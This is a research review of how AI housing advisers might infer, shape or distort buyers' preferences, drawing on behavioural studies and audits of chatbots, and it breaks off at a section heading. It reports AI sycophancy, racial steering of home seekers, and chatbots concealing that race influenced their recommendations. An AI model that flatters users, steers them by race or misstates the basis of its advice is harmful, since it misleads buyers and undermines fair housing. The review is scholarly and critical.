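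Buyers can also carry habits over from an old city. In *Mistake #37* (2006), Simonsohn and Loewenstein studied 928 American households that had moved between cities. Households from expensive cities rented more expensive homes than households from cheap cities did, and adjusted their spending after living in the new city for a while. Simonsohn and Loewenstein concluded that the movers weren't sure how much they wanted to spend on housing and used their old city as a guide.

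Saccarola (2026), in *Geographic Price Extrapolation, Learning, and Housing Search*, criticizes that study for having no data on wealth and only rough controls for local market conditions. He used Danish public registers, which record every house sale and the buyer's income, savings and debts, to compare what newcomers and locals paid for similar homes in the same area at the same time. Buyers from more expensive areas overpaid by roughly 0.4% for every 10% difference in prices between the two areas. For a typical large gap (one standard deviation), that comes to about $11,300 on the median Danish house. Buyers from cheaper areas paid close to the local price.

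Saccarola attributes the lopsided result to how buyers learn during a search. Both groups start with mistaken ideas of local prices. A buyer from an expensive area bids high, and a seller accepts before the buyer discovers the mistake. A buyer from a cheap area bids low and learns from being turned down. In a survey of prospective American buyers, Saccarola found matching mistakes in their beliefs about prices in places they were considering. If he is right, an AI system that finds a suitable house in the first week could lead more buyers to act on these mistakes, because they would have less time to learn local prices.

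The two explanations call for different advice. A list of recent local sales corrects a mistaken belief about prices. It does little for a client who knows the prices but whose sense of a normal amount to spend comes from San Francisco. Both explanations could be true, since Saccarola measured overpayment for comparable homes, while Simonsohn and Loewenstein measured total spending on rent.

The asking price can distort a buyer's judgement. In *Experts, Amateurs, and Real Estate* (1987), Northcraft and Neale had students and estate agents tour a house and read information packets that were identical except for the asking price. Agents who saw $65,900 valued the house at $67,811 on average, and agents who saw $83,900 valued it at $75,190, so 41% of the $18,000 difference in asking price carried over to their valuations. The students' figure was 48%, so experience helped very little. This effect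 is called anchoring, where an estimate shifts towards a number somebody happens to have seen. The agents mostly denied that the asking price had influenced them. Outside an experiment, giving the asking price some weight is reasonable, because a seller often knows things about a house that a visitor can't see, but it's hard to say how much weight is too much.

### From the average buyer to this client

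These findings give an adviser a reason to question a stated wish. If buyers tend to overrate a pool in July, it is fair to ask a client in July how often she would swim. But the adviser knows only how buyers err on average, which may not be how a particular client errs. An average overestimate of 0.25 points could mean that every buyer overestimates by that amount, or that one in four overestimates by a full point and the other three are exactly right. In the second case, an adviser that corrected every client's forecast would make most of them worse.

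Odermatt and Stutzer's results suggest that buyers do differ in this way. All of the measurable error came from the buyers who cared most about income, success and possessions. Those who cared more about family and friends expected less from the house and got more, but this group was smaller, and the estimate is so imprecise that their average error could have been nearly 0.3 points.

The study doesn't support an AI adviser discounting a client's enthusiasm for a house because a few remarks suggest she is materialistic. The researchers sorted people by their answers to direct questions about what mattered to them, and even then found only a difference between group averages. A guess based on a remark about kitchen counters would be much less reliable.

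The studies also judge homes by satisfaction, but a client may want something else. A mother might choose a home that gives her a worse drive and a slightly worse mood so that her son can stay at his school. She could predict her own satisfaction perfectly and still make this choice without being mistaken.

### Can an adviser subtract the mistakes?

Some economists have hoped to use psychologists' findings about what distorts choices to estimate the distortion, subtract it, and treat what remains as the person's true preference. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden named this approach preference purification and criticized it in *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016). They argue that it treats each person as a perfectly rational agent with coherent preferences, inside a faulty psychological shell that produces anchoring and projection bias.

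Their objection is that nobody has shown that the inner agent exists, and that removing a person's mistakes would not necessarily leave one consistent ranking. Their example is a cafeteria customer who takes whichever of cake or fruit is at the front of the counter. Even with complete information, unlimited attention and perfect self-control, he might still feel more like cake when he sees the cake first. He would have made no error of reasoning to correct, and nothing about him would settle whether he "really" prefers cake or fruit. The objection goes further than the doubts about a "true self" that Sugden raised with Kahneman, because it holds even if the customer is never confused.

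The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied in *On the Econ Within* (2016) that economists can correct people's mistakes without believing in an inner rational agent. This seems right for many mistakes. If a man drinks from a glass of petrol because he thinks it is gin, a friend can point out the error without a theory of his deeper preferences. The same is true of a buyer who thinks local houses cost twice what they do.

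The reply works best when someone can identify the mistake without first knowing what the client prefers. This is possible for a wrong belief about prices and, at least in principle, for a wrong forecast of how often she will swim, because she could count. It is harder when a client cares more about the garden after a sunny viewing and more about the commute after a traffic jam, since she may have every fact right on both days. An adviser that treats her judgment on one of those days as distorted has already decided how much gardens and commutes should matter to her.

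The couple will accept a 40-minute drive to get three bedrooms for under $450,000. The research doesn't support an adviser who tries to purify this preference by assuming that people underestimate the misery of commuting, putting the couple's true limit at 25 minutes, and quietly moving the more distant houses down the list. Several studies found no general effect, and the ones that did give no figure for how far a stated limit is off. If Infante and colleagues are right, the couple may not have an exact limit beneath the one they stated. They could reasonably settle on 40 minutes after seeing one set of houses and 30 after seeing another.

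The adviser can still look for particular mistakes. The drive may take 40 minutes on a Sunday but an hour at eight on a weekday morning. The couple may also be accepting a long commute because they are used to one. Another study by Simonsohn, described by Stutzer and Frey, found that Americans who moved from cities with long commutes chose longer commutes in their new city too. The adviser can also check whether the one who drives can work from home on some days. Wilson and Gilbert report that football fans who first thought about everything else going on in their lives made more moderate predictions about how a win or a loss would affect them, so it might help the couple to talk through an ordinary Tuesday, from the nursery run to bedtime. If they still accept the drive after all this, the adviser may think they are giving up too much for a bedroom, but it would be disagreeing with them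 about what matters rather than correcting a mistake.

An adviser can also influence clients by choosing which of their wishes to question. One that always raised the research on commuting but never asked whether a third bedroom was worth the money would push clients towards smaller homes near work, even if each question was fair. An agent whose commission rises with the price has a reason to do the opposite. The evidence that people overestimate what they will get from a purchase applies to the bedroom at least as well as the commuting research applies to the drive to work, so an adviser that questions one should question the other.

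## Can an adviser's guess create the want it describes?

If an AI adviser wrongly calls a couple "walkable-neighbourhood people", they may come to see themselves that way, and the description could be accurate a month later. Psychologists and marketing researchers have studied several ways this could happen, and some of their findings have held up much better than others.

### Labels

People tend to act in line with what others say they are. In a classic study, people who had just given to charity were more likely to give again if somebody called them "charitable" (recounted in The Conversation's *Online ads know who you are, but can they change you too?*). Summers, Smith and Reczek (2016), in *An Audience of One*, argue that an ad can also work as a label. If a person thinks a company picked an ad for her because of what she did online, she can infer from the ad what the company thinks she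 is like.

Ohio State University's *Targeted online ads can actually change how you view yourself* (2016) describes an experiment in which 188 students browsed the internet for ten minutes and then saw an ad for a made-up restaurant that served "sophisticated" American classics. Everyone saw the same ad, but the researchers told some students that it was based on their browsing, told others that it was based on traits like their age and gender, and gave the rest no reason. Students in the browsing group were more likely to say the ad implied that they had sophisticated tastes in food, and to say they would buy a discount voucher for the restaurant. Students who thought the ad was based on their age and gender were no keener on the voucher than those given no reason. In another experiment, people who thought they had been shown an ad for a green product because of their behaviour were more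 likely to donate to an environmental cause later.

The students were reacting to a belief about where the ad came from, and an AI adviser gives its clients much better grounds for a belief about where its advice came from. When it says "You mentioned that you like your evenings out, so you'd probably want restaurants nearby", it tells the couple which remark its guess is based on. If Summers and colleagues are right, the guess should affect how the couple see themselves more than a brochure for the same street would.

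The label has to be plausible to have an effect. Ads for outdoor products had no effect on people with no interest in the outdoors, so an adviser probably couldn't turn committed drivers into walkers by calling them walkers. This limit doesn't protect the couple much, because they have a toddler and like evenings out, which makes "walkable-neighbourhood people" a plausible label even if it is false.

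The size and reliability of the effect are open to doubt. FORRT's *Journal of Consumer Research*, a catalogue of attempts to replicate findings from the journal that published the study, lists 38 papers. Replications failed for 24, succeeded for seven and gave mixed results for seven. The catalogue has no entry for Summers and colleagues, so their result may be untested. Researchers may also prefer to retest findings they already doubt, which would make the journal's record look worse than it is.

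A related finding about labels has replicated poorly. Two small experiments had suggested that messages describing people as voters, rather than as people who vote, greatly raised turnout. Two larger experiments found no effect, and *Voting behavior is unaffected by subtle linguistic cues* reports a third, run during the 2016 American presidential election, that also found none. These failures don't settle whether an adviser's guess can create a want, because a noun in a mass mailing is a much weaker label than a guess about one couple based on what they said. But the positive results concern vouchers and donations, and nobody has shown that a label's effect is lasting or strong enough to make a couple give up a third bedroom.

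### Choices people never made

There is more direct evidence that people can come to prefer something because they believe they already chose it. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (2013), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 40 people 15 pairs of face photographs and asked them to pick the more attractive face in each pair. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the face they had turned down, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants spotted 11% of the swaps at once and another 9% when they rated the faces shortly afterwards. In a further 13% of cases, they said at the end that something had seemed strange. In the remaining cases, they explained a choice they had never made and showed no sign of noticing, which psychologists call choice blindness.

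Participants then chose again from the same pairs, this time with no swaps. They picked the same face as before in 93% of the ordinary pairs, but in only 57% of the pairs that had been swapped. When they hadn't noticed the swap, they picked the same face only 44% of the time, so in most of those pairs they now chose the face they had first rejected.

They had also spent longer looking at that face, which alone might have made them like it. In a second experiment, the researchers had 20 people hold the card showing the rejected face for ten seconds, without suggesting that they had chosen it. These people stuck with their original choice 78% of the time, compared with 62% for people who had been through the card trick. Johansson and colleagues think that people work out what they like partly from what they believe they chose.

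An AI adviser could produce the same situation by accident. Suppose the couple say they are torn between the walkable street and the third bedroom, and the assistant records "prefers walkable street". If it remembers priorities, as RealAssist does, it might open a week later with "Since walkability is your top priority", and the couple might accept this as a record of their own decision.

The effect also occurs in ordinary shopping, not only in snap judgements of faces. Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, let supermarket shoppers choose between two jams or two teas and then secretly switched the containers. Shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the flavours were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

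However, many people who say nothing about a swap may have noticed it. For *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025), researchers in Tübingen and Zurich had 41 people choose between photographs on a computer, then showed each person the wrong photograph eight times. Participants objected to 56% of the swaps. Afterwards, the researchers revealed the trick and asked them to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet of all the pairs. Participants identified 84% of the swapped pairs and rarely picked an unswapped one. Their pupils had also widened at the wrong photographs, including ones they hadn't objected to. Of the ten people who never objected, nine said they had thought the wrong photographs were part of the experiment.

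Johansson and colleagues had already replied to this kind of objection. In their study, people who reported a swap went on to pick their original face 82% of the time, far more often than people who stayed silent. If the silent ones had noticed too, they should have done the same. This argument is reasonable but not decisive, because someone with a strong preference for one face would be both quicker to notice a swap and more likely to choose that face again. The two teams' methods also differed, in that the Tübingen participants had five seconds to study each wrong photograph and nobody used sleight of hand to make the swap look impossible.

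When a client agrees with an adviser's wrong guess about what she wants, the adviser is misled whether she believes the guess or is only being polite. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) makes this point about the people whose ratings developers use to train AI models. Wu asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI answers, then showed them the rejected answer under a heading that said they had selected it. They didn't report 91% of the 200 swaps, and a rater who noticed but said nothing would have left the same wrong label in the data as one who was fooled. For the client, though, the difference could matter a great deal. She can ignore a guess she knows is wrong, but if she believes it, she may start judging houses by a priority she never had.

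Whether people object to a mistake also depends on who made it. Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025), in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, found that participants reported more swaps when the experimenter seemed less reliable. If the same is true of AI, clients would correct a polished assistant less often than a clumsy one, even if both were wrong equally often.

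### Descriptions that fit anyone

Sometimes clients agree with a description because it fits nearly everybody. Forer (1949), in *The Fallacy of Personal Validation*, gave the 39 students in his psychology class a personality test and, a week later, a typed sketch with each student's name on it. Every sketch contained the same 13 statements, mostly from a newsstand astrology book, including claims that the reader tended to be self-critical and sometimes doubted her decisions. On average, students marked 10.2 of the 13 as true of themselves, and only five rated the sketch below 4 out of 5 for how well it revealed their basic characteristics.

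Most of the students probably were self-critical, but they were wrong to conclude that the test had revealed something about them. Later researchers have replicated the study's finding many times, according to *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024). A housing adviser could make the same impression by saying, "You want somewhere private, but you don't want to feel cut off." Nearly every buyer would agree, but the statement wouldn't help any of them choose between two houses.

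The students' trust in the test hardly depended on how well the sketch described them. The most critical student accepted only five statements and rated the sketch 2 out of 5, but still rated the test 4. A buyer could reject half of what an assistant says about her and still think that it understands people. Forer recommended testing such methods on varied predictions that distinguish one client from another. He also thought that people are easier to mislead when they judge a whole description than when they judge each statement separately, so an adviser has reason to ask about one need at a time.

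People can also believe made-up statements about their behaviour when they think an AI produced them. In *Super-intelligence or Superstition?* (Lee, Amores and colleagues, 2024), 238 people played an investment game and then read predictions about their own future investing. The researchers had invented all the predictions but attributed them to an AI system, astrology or a personality test. People who received a favourable AI prediction rated its validity at about 5 on a seven-point scale. Unfavourable predictions scored 1.2 points lower, and astrology scored 0.7 points lower than AI. The researchers found no evidence that more analytical people were harder to convince.

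A client may therefore agree with a guess partly because it is pleasant to hear. Clients will probably agree more readily with "You're the kind of people who'd get to know their neighbours" than with "You'd resent the mortgage", whichever is true. The study couldn't test whether people believe accurate predictions more than false ones, because it contained no accurate predictions.

### Questions and scores

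Asking about a purchase may make it more likely, even though a question seems safer than a label because it asserts nothing. *Does Measuring Intent Change Behavior?* (Morwitz, Johnson and Schmittlein, 1993) compared households that a survey had asked about plans to buy a car with households it hadn't asked. Over the next six months, the first group were about a third more likely to buy one. Being asked repeatedly made people with little intention of buying even less likely to do so, which suggests that questions can strengthen a leaning people already have. The effect is probably smaller in general, since *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (Wood and colleagues, 2016) pooled more than a hundred tests and found a small average effect.

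A number can also influence clients. In *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013) showed people a predicted rating for a television programme, then had them watch it and give their own rating. The researchers had set some predictions too high and others too low, and viewers' ratings moved towards the number they had seen. The effect was weaker when viewers had reason to think the system was unreliable. In a further experiment with jokes, larger distortions moved people's ratings further.

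This is anchoring, the same effect that the asking price had on estate agents' valuations. The viewers had just watched the programme, so they could compare the number with their own experience. A couple who see "92% match" beside a house have never lived there, so they have no such experience to compare with the score. If the assistant then treats their enthusiasm as evidence that its prediction was accurate, it is partly measuring the effect of its own score.

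### What a "yes" is worth

Suppose an adviser makes 100 guesses about unstated needs, and 40 of them describe real needs, meaning that the client would have given something up for the feature before anybody mentioned it. Clients say "yes, that's me" to 90% of the real needs (36) and 60% of the false ones (also 36). An accepted guess therefore has a 50% chance of being real, up from 40% before the client answered, so the adviser has learned very little from the answer.

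If clients accepted only 10% of false guesses, they would accept 36 real needs and six false ones, and a "yes" would raise the probability to 86%. In general, if *p* is the share of guesses that are real, *a* the share of real ones that clients accept, and *b* the share of false ones that they accept:

*P(real | yes) = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)*

The table keeps *p* at 40% and *a* at 90%.

| False guesses that clients accept (*b*) | Chance the need is real after a "yes" | Chance the need is real after a "no" |
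|---|---|---|
| 10% | 86% | 7% |
| 30% | 67% | 9% |
| 60% | 50% | 14% |
| 90% | 40% | 40% |

When clients are agreeable, an adviser learns more from a "no" than from a "yes". If clients accept 60% of false guesses, a "no" lowers the chance that the need is real from 40% to 14%, while a "yes" raises it only to 50%. If clients accept true and false guesses equally often, the adviser learns nothing from either answer.

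Nobody seems to have measured how often home buyers accept wrong guesses about what they want. In the experiments with photographs and AI answers, people let 44% and 91% of wrong statements pass, but those statements were about choices they had just made. A guess about an unstated need is harder to check against memory, so the rate might be higher. But people may also feel freer to reject a guess than to dispute what looks like a record of their choice.

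The adviser can't solve this by tracking how often clients agree with it. Clients accept 72 of its 100 guesses in the 60% case and only 42 in the 10% case. A company that judged its assistant by agreement would prefer the first result, although the clients' answers are far more informative in the second case.

The calculation also assumes that the adviser's guess doesn't change whether a client has the need. If labels change how people see themselves, some of the 36 false guesses that clients accepted will become real wants. If the adviser asked those clients again a month later, they would say "yes" more confidently, and the adviser would mistake this for proof that its original guess was right.

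An experiment could measure both how often clients accept false guesses and how often the guesses come true:

1. Before any suggestion, clients choose between pairs of houses that differ in price, size, walking distance and several other features. Their choices show what they would give up for each feature.
2. The assistant infers a need from each client's remarks. A random draw decides whether the client hears that guess, a guess the assistant made about somebody else, or no guess at all. The wording is equally confident in both kinds of guess.
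3. Clients say whether the guess fits them.
4. A few weeks later, they choose between pairs of houses again.

The false acceptance rate is the share of clients who say "yes" to a need that their earlier choices showed no sign of. The second set of choices tests whether the guess created a want. If people who heard somebody else's guess about walkability will give up more for walkability than similar people who heard nothing, the guess has changed what they want.

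The experiment would have to be fairly large. Suppose clients accept 90% of real needs and 60% of false ones, and that 40% of the guesses about themselves are right, compared with 20% of the borrowed guesses. Clients would then accept 72% of the guesses about themselves and 66% of the borrowed ones. The experiment would need about 930 clients in each of the two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

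Choosing between houses in the first step might itself change what clients want, so some clients should skip it. The researchers should also ask at the end which guesses had seemed wrong, to separate clients who believed a false guess from those who were only being polite. A harder problem is that giving false guesses to people who are about to spend $450,000 would be wrong. The researchers could use imaginary house hunts instead, but clients would have less reason to think carefully. They could also explain the experiment before anyone made an offer, but the explanation might not undo the effect.

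### How readily people act on AI advice

The main studies of personal advice from AI suggest that people act on much of what a chatbot tells them, though none looked at buying a home. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial run for the UK government's AI Security Institute with a representative sample of 2,302 British adults. Most spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with OpenAI's GPT-4o, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal issue said they had followed its advice, compared with 59.5% of the control group.

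People followed high-stakes advice more than 60% of the time, and the researchers found no reliable difference between high and low stakes. AI models scored the stakes by how consequential the advice was, how hard it would be to reverse and how much time it would take. Buying a house is high on all three. But most of the conversations were about fairly minor problems, and participants themselves reported whether they had followed the advice. Someone who had already planned to see a doctor could truthfully say that she had followed the advice to see one.

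People were also more likely to follow advice that surprised them, though this was only a correlation. A guess about a need the buyer hasn't stated will often be surprising. Giving the model personal details about participants raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. Housing assistants that remember a buyer's budget, family and habits would have far more personal details to use.

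People followed the advice at a high rate, but the trial showed no sign that it helped them. Those who had discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse than the hobby group straight after the conversation, and no different at the follow-up two or three weeks later. That is too soon to judge a change of career, let alone a house purchase, so the advice might still have done some good eventually.

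Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has looked for signs that its users hand over their judgement to AI. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI classifiers to examine 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. Among other things, they looked for "value judgment distortion potential", which arises when a user leaves moral judgements, or her understanding of her own values, to the AI. Between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations were severe cases.

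This low rate is not very reassuring about house hunting, because the threshold for a severe case was high. In such a case, a user might say that she trusted only the AI's ethical guidance. The couple's conversation would probably count as "mild" at most, meaning that the AI may subtly influence a user who still makes up her own mind.

The classifiers found no case in which a user's value judgements had actually become distorted, but Sharma and colleagues warn that they may have missed some. They could only look for signs within a conversation, such as a user saying she regretted listening to the AI, and few people go back to a chatbot to say so. An implanted want would be even harder to find. A client who has come to want a walkable street, and buys a house on one, may never regret it or suspect that the idea came from her adviser.

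User approval wouldn't expose the problem either. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs-up more often than average. People who rate conversations may not be typical, and some may like having decisions made for them.

AI advisers can also fail in the opposite way, by never questioning what a client says she wants. Researchers call this sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users or flatter them. Myra Cheng and colleagues studied it in a paper published in *Science* in March 2026. According to Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, they tested 11 models on questions about personal conflicts, and the models endorsed the user's position 49% more often than people did. The team also had more than 2,400 people discuss such conflicts with either a sycophantic AI or a more critical one.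 Those who talked to the sycophantic AI became surer that they were in the right, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. They rated it no less objective than the other participants rated the critical one.

A sycophantic housing assistant would praise the couple's plan for three bedrooms and a 40-minute drive without asking whether they had tried the drive at eight in the morning. It could also make its own wrong guesses harder to correct. If it guessed that they wanted a walkable neighbourhood and they agreed out of politeness, it would treat this as their stated preference and might keep praising it for the rest of the search.

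## What needs do current AI models attribute to clients?

Nobody seems to have published a list of the needs that AI housing assistants attribute to buyers, but researchers have sent models many copies of the same request, changing one detail about the client each time, and compared the recommendations. Most of these audits concern race, because American fair housing law forbids steering, which means directing home seekers towards or away from areas based on race or another protected characteristic.

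In an informal audit described in The Pennsylvania Gazette, Elizabeth Delmelle, who teaches city planning at the University of Pennsylvania, asked ChatGPT whether Kensington, in Philadelphia, was a good place to raise small children. It said no, at least for most of the area. She then said she was asking for a friend's family, who were Black, and asked whether that changed the advice. This time ChatGPT said Kensington was a fine option. One conversation is weak evidence, and she invited a different answer by asking whether the advice changed, so the formal audits use thousands of separate requests.

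### The same wish, different neighbourhoods

Liu, So and colleagues (2024) reported the first large audit in *Racial Steering by Large Language Models*. They sent GPT-4 168,000 prompts about renting and buying in the ten largest American cities where minorities make up most of the population. GPT-4 steered people by race, and the areas it recommended to minority home seekers scored lower on an index of opportunity. When people didn't state their race, its recommendations were most like those it gave White people, a pattern the researchers call default whiteness.

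Samad, Lam and colleagues (2026) extended this work in *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment* for the National Fair Housing Alliance, an American civil rights organization. They tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1, DeepSeek V3, Mistral Large and Grok 2. Newer models have since replaced all seven, so the results apply to an earlier generation.

Each model played an estate agent in Chicago, Houston, Los Angeles or New York, and suggested five zip codes (postal areas) for a buyer from out of state. The prompt called the buyer Black, Hispanic or White, or didn't mention race. There were three conditions:

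- **Race only.** The prompt contained nothing else about the buyer.
- **Lifestyle.** The prompt added one of four descriptions. One was close to the couple's case, a three-bedroom house on walkable streets near nightlife, shops and restaurants. Another was a family with two small children who wanted a quiet area, good schools, parks, safety and community.
- **Inference.** The prompt added a lifestyle and told the model to infer two to four likely priorities from its "career experience" and choose zip codes to match.

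In the inference condition, the models had to do what the AI did when it decided that the couple needed a walkable street.

To measure steering, Samad and colleagues counted how often a model recommended each zip code to a group of buyers. They then compared those counts with the share of residents who belonged to the same group, using Spearman's rank correlation:

*ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))*

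Here *n* is the number of zip codes, and *d* is the difference between a zip code's rank by share of residents and its rank by number of recommendations. Suppose a model recommends five zip codes to Black buyers. *ρ* is 1 if the zip code with the largest share of Black residents comes up most often, the one with the next largest share comes up second most often, and so on. If the top two swap places and so do the bottom two, the squared differences add up to 4 and *ρ* is 0.8. A negative *ρ* means the model mostly recommended areas where fewer of the buyer's own group live.

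The table shows how many of the seven models had a statistically significant correlation, and whether they steered buyers towards or away from their own group.

| Buyer | City | Race only | Lifestyle | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Chicago | 1 towards | 2 towards | 2 towards |
| Black | Houston | 1 towards | 2 away | None |
| Black | Los Angeles | 3 towards | 2 towards | 2 towards |
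| Black | New York | 1 towards | 2 towards | 1 towards |
| Hispanic | Chicago | 1 towards | 1 towards | None |
| Hispanic | Houston | 1 away | 3 away | 3 away |
| Hispanic | Los Angeles | 2 towards | None | 1 towards |
| Hispanic | New York | 2 towards | 2 away | 1 away |
| White | Chicago | 2 towards | 1 towards, 1 away | 2 towards |
| White | Houston | 1 towards | 4 towards | 3 towards |
| White | Los Angeles | 2 towards | 2 towards | 3 towards |
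| White | New York | 1 towards | 3 towards | 2 towards |

Adding a lifestyle raised the number of significant results from 18 to 25. The whole increase came from models steering buyers away from their own group, which rose from one case to eight. Steering towards the buyer's own group stayed at 17 cases overall, but rose from six to ten for White buyers and fell from five to one for Hispanic buyers.

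Some of these results are probably chance. Each condition allowed up to 84 correlations, of which about four would look significant even if no model steered anyone, and Samad and colleagues report no correction for this. Chance can't account for 18 or 25 significant results, but it could easily account for a difference of one model in a single city. Weak steering may also have been easier to detect in the lifestyle condition, which used four descriptions while the race-only condition used a single prompt, so models probably named more zip codes. The weakest significant correlation was 0.37 with race only and 0.24 with a lifestyle.

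Asking the models to infer priorities had no consistent effect. Significant steering disappeared for Black buyers in Houston and Hispanic buyers in Chicago. Claude's correlation for Black buyers fell from 0.55 to 0.45 in Chicago but rose from 0.38 to 0.45 in New York. Samad and colleagues say that inference reversed the direction of steering for Hispanic buyers in New York and Houston. However, their tables show the reversal in New York as soon as the prompt included a lifestyle, and the one significant result for Hispanic buyers in Houston was already negative when the prompt gave only race.

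A correlation for one group doesn't prove that a model treated that group differently. In Houston, after the inference step, models recommended zip codes with more White residents to Black and Hispanic buyers as well, so they may have been recommending much the same places to everyone.

The difference in treatment was clearest in Chicago. When the family with small children was Black, GPT-4o and Claude suggested majority-Black zip codes on the South Side, many of which scored low on an index of income, unemployment and similar measures. When the family was White, Hispanic or of unstated race, the models mostly answered the same request with North Side zip codes, which generally scored higher. When the lifestyle description specified a budget and a 30-minute commute, there was little steering outside Houston. This may be because a commute limit leaves a model less to interpret than "a strong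 sense of safety and community" does.

Samad and colleagues conclude that models may interpret the same wish differently depending on who expresses it. The Chicago results fit that conclusion, but they also fit a simpler explanation, which is that the word "Black" in a prompt makes majority-Black areas more likely in the answer, whatever else the buyer asks for. The priorities that the models inferred could help distinguish between these explanations, but the paper doesn't report them.

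Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024), in *Stereotype or Personalization?*, asked seven chatbots of that time to recommend neighbourhoods in New York, Los Angeles and Chicago. Some prompts stated the user's race, and others hinted at it through dialect or a mention of something associated with one group. Stating the user's race changed the recommendations most. Mentioning something associated with a group had a smaller but consistent effect, and dialect had very little.

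Dialect did affect the reasons, though. All the users described the same transport needs, but the chatbots put more emphasis on subways and buses for Black users, bike lanes for Hispanic users and access by car for Asian users. The chatbots attributed these unstated needs to people because of their dialect. When the researchers asked whether race had influenced the recommendations, the chatbots' answers tended to hide that it had.

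### Choosing from a fixed list

The steering audits show where models send people, but not whether a better home was available. In *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum*, Lo (2026) tested this with newer models, mainly OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Lo invented 150 New York renters, each with a maximum rent, a minimum number of bedrooms and a maximum commute. For each renter, the model had to pick the best five of 120 real listings. Forty of the listings met all three requirements and 80 narrowly failed one.

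It was very good at following the requirements. Only 1.8% of its picks broke one, compared with 66.6% of random picks. It was much worse at choosing among the listings that qualified, since 39.0% of its picks were strictly dominated.

A listing is strictly dominated if another one is at least as good on rent, commute and bedrooms, and better on at least one of them. Take two one-bedroom flats:

- Flat A costs $3,900 a month and is 32 minutes from work.
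- Flat B costs $3,000 a month and is 28 minutes from work.

Flat B dominates flat A because a renter who cares only about these three things has no reason to choose A, however she weighs money against time. If B were 35 minutes away, neither would dominate the other, because some renters would pay $900 to save three minutes. With this measure, Lo didn't have to assume anything about how much a minute is worth to a renter. In the dominated cases, the better listing was typically $900 a month cheaper and 3.5 minutes closer.

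The 39% figure depends heavily on how many suitable listings the model sees, because each extra listing is another chance for something to beat its pick. A flat that is the best of three may well not be the best of 300. Lo varied the list for 80 of the renters:

| Listings shown | Suitable listings | Picks strictly dominated | Rent above the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20 | 17.6% | $518 a month |
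| 60 | 30 | 28.0% | $547 a month |
| 120 | 40 | 39.2% | $564 a month |
| 120 | About 60 | 48.5% | $561 a month |
| 120 | About 89 | 51.1% | $551 a month |

The last column is the rent gap, the difference between the median rent of the model's suitable picks and the median rent of the five listings that best fit the renter's stated priority. The gap hardly changes, so it is the better figure to compare across studies. In the main test it was $498, compared with $261 for random picks. The model's picks were more expensive partly because they were closer to work. But the $498 figure averages over renters who put rent first and others who put commute or location first, some of whom might have been happy to pay more.

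A second experiment avoids this problem by keeping the renter and the listings the same and changing one sentence. When the renter said that rent, rather than commute, mattered most, the median rent of the model's picks fell from $3,280 to $2,634 a month, and the median commute rose from 13 minutes to 25. The picks still cost $606 a month more than the five cheapest suitable listings. An explicit rule to minimize rent and use commute only to break ties within $50 made no meaningful difference. Claude Opus 5 behaved almost the same way.

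Lo doesn't know what causes the remaining gap, but models may be bad at sorting long lists. When Lo showed only suitable listings and gave the explicit rule, the cheapest one appeared in 93.7% of answers with ten listings, but in 53.5% with 80. Part of that drop is expected, because five random picks would include the cheapest of ten listings half the time and the cheapest of 80 only 6% of the time. Still, a few lines of code would find the cheapest listing every time, and Lo recommends leaving such sorting to code.

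The model may instead have been acting on a need the renter never mentioned. It had each listing's address, and a flat that costs $900 more than a larger or closer one may be in a nicer building or on a nicer street. If the model favoured such places for a renter who had put rent first, it attributed to her a taste she hadn't expressed. Lo's data on rent, commute and bedrooms can't show whether this happened.

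### Why one audit found steering and the other didn't

Lo also tested whether the renter's identity affected the picks. Some requests ended with a name that Americans tend to associate with White or Black people, and others mentioned a housing voucher. Only one of 48 comparisons showed a significant effect, with mention of a voucher reducing Claude's rent gap by $27.60 a month, which favours the renter. Lo doesn't count this as bias, since the picks varied more when the same model received the same request twice. Lo found no significant effects in another 105 comparisons of the income, rents and racial make-up of the areas around the recommended flats.

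This is compatible with the finding of Samad and colleagues because the models had different tasks. In their audit, a model could name any zip code in the city, whereas in Lo's it could only choose from listings it received. Steering may happen mainly when a model can choose where to look.

Restricting a model to a fixed list of neighbourhoods may not prevent racial bias in its recommendations. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, had 16 models choose from a list of 20 neighbourhoods in each city for users who said they were Black or White. The researchers measured how far each model favoured White users when recommending better-off neighbourhoods. Larger models tended to show more bias than smaller ones in the same family. They also tended to score lower on a questionnaire about racist attitudes, so a model's answers to direct questions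 about race are a poor guide to its advice.

Several other differences could explain why Lo found no effect. A signed name is a weaker signal than a statement of race. The renters gave exact limits, and their listings came with a rent and a commute time, which left less to interpret. The listings came from the expensive end of the market, where areas differed less, so there was less scope for steering. The models were also newer. Lo proposes giving the same requests and identity cues to a model that ranks a fixed list, one that retrieves its own listings, and one that names neighbourhoods freely. Nobody seems to have run this experiment yet.

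Assistants on property websites recommend real listings, so they seem closer to Lo's test. But a request for "somewhere good for a family" is too vague to search on. If a model chooses which areas count as good for this family before the search begins, that choice is as unconstrained as it was for the models that named zip codes, and even a perfectly fair ranking of the results can't correct it.

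### An unstated need that may be sound

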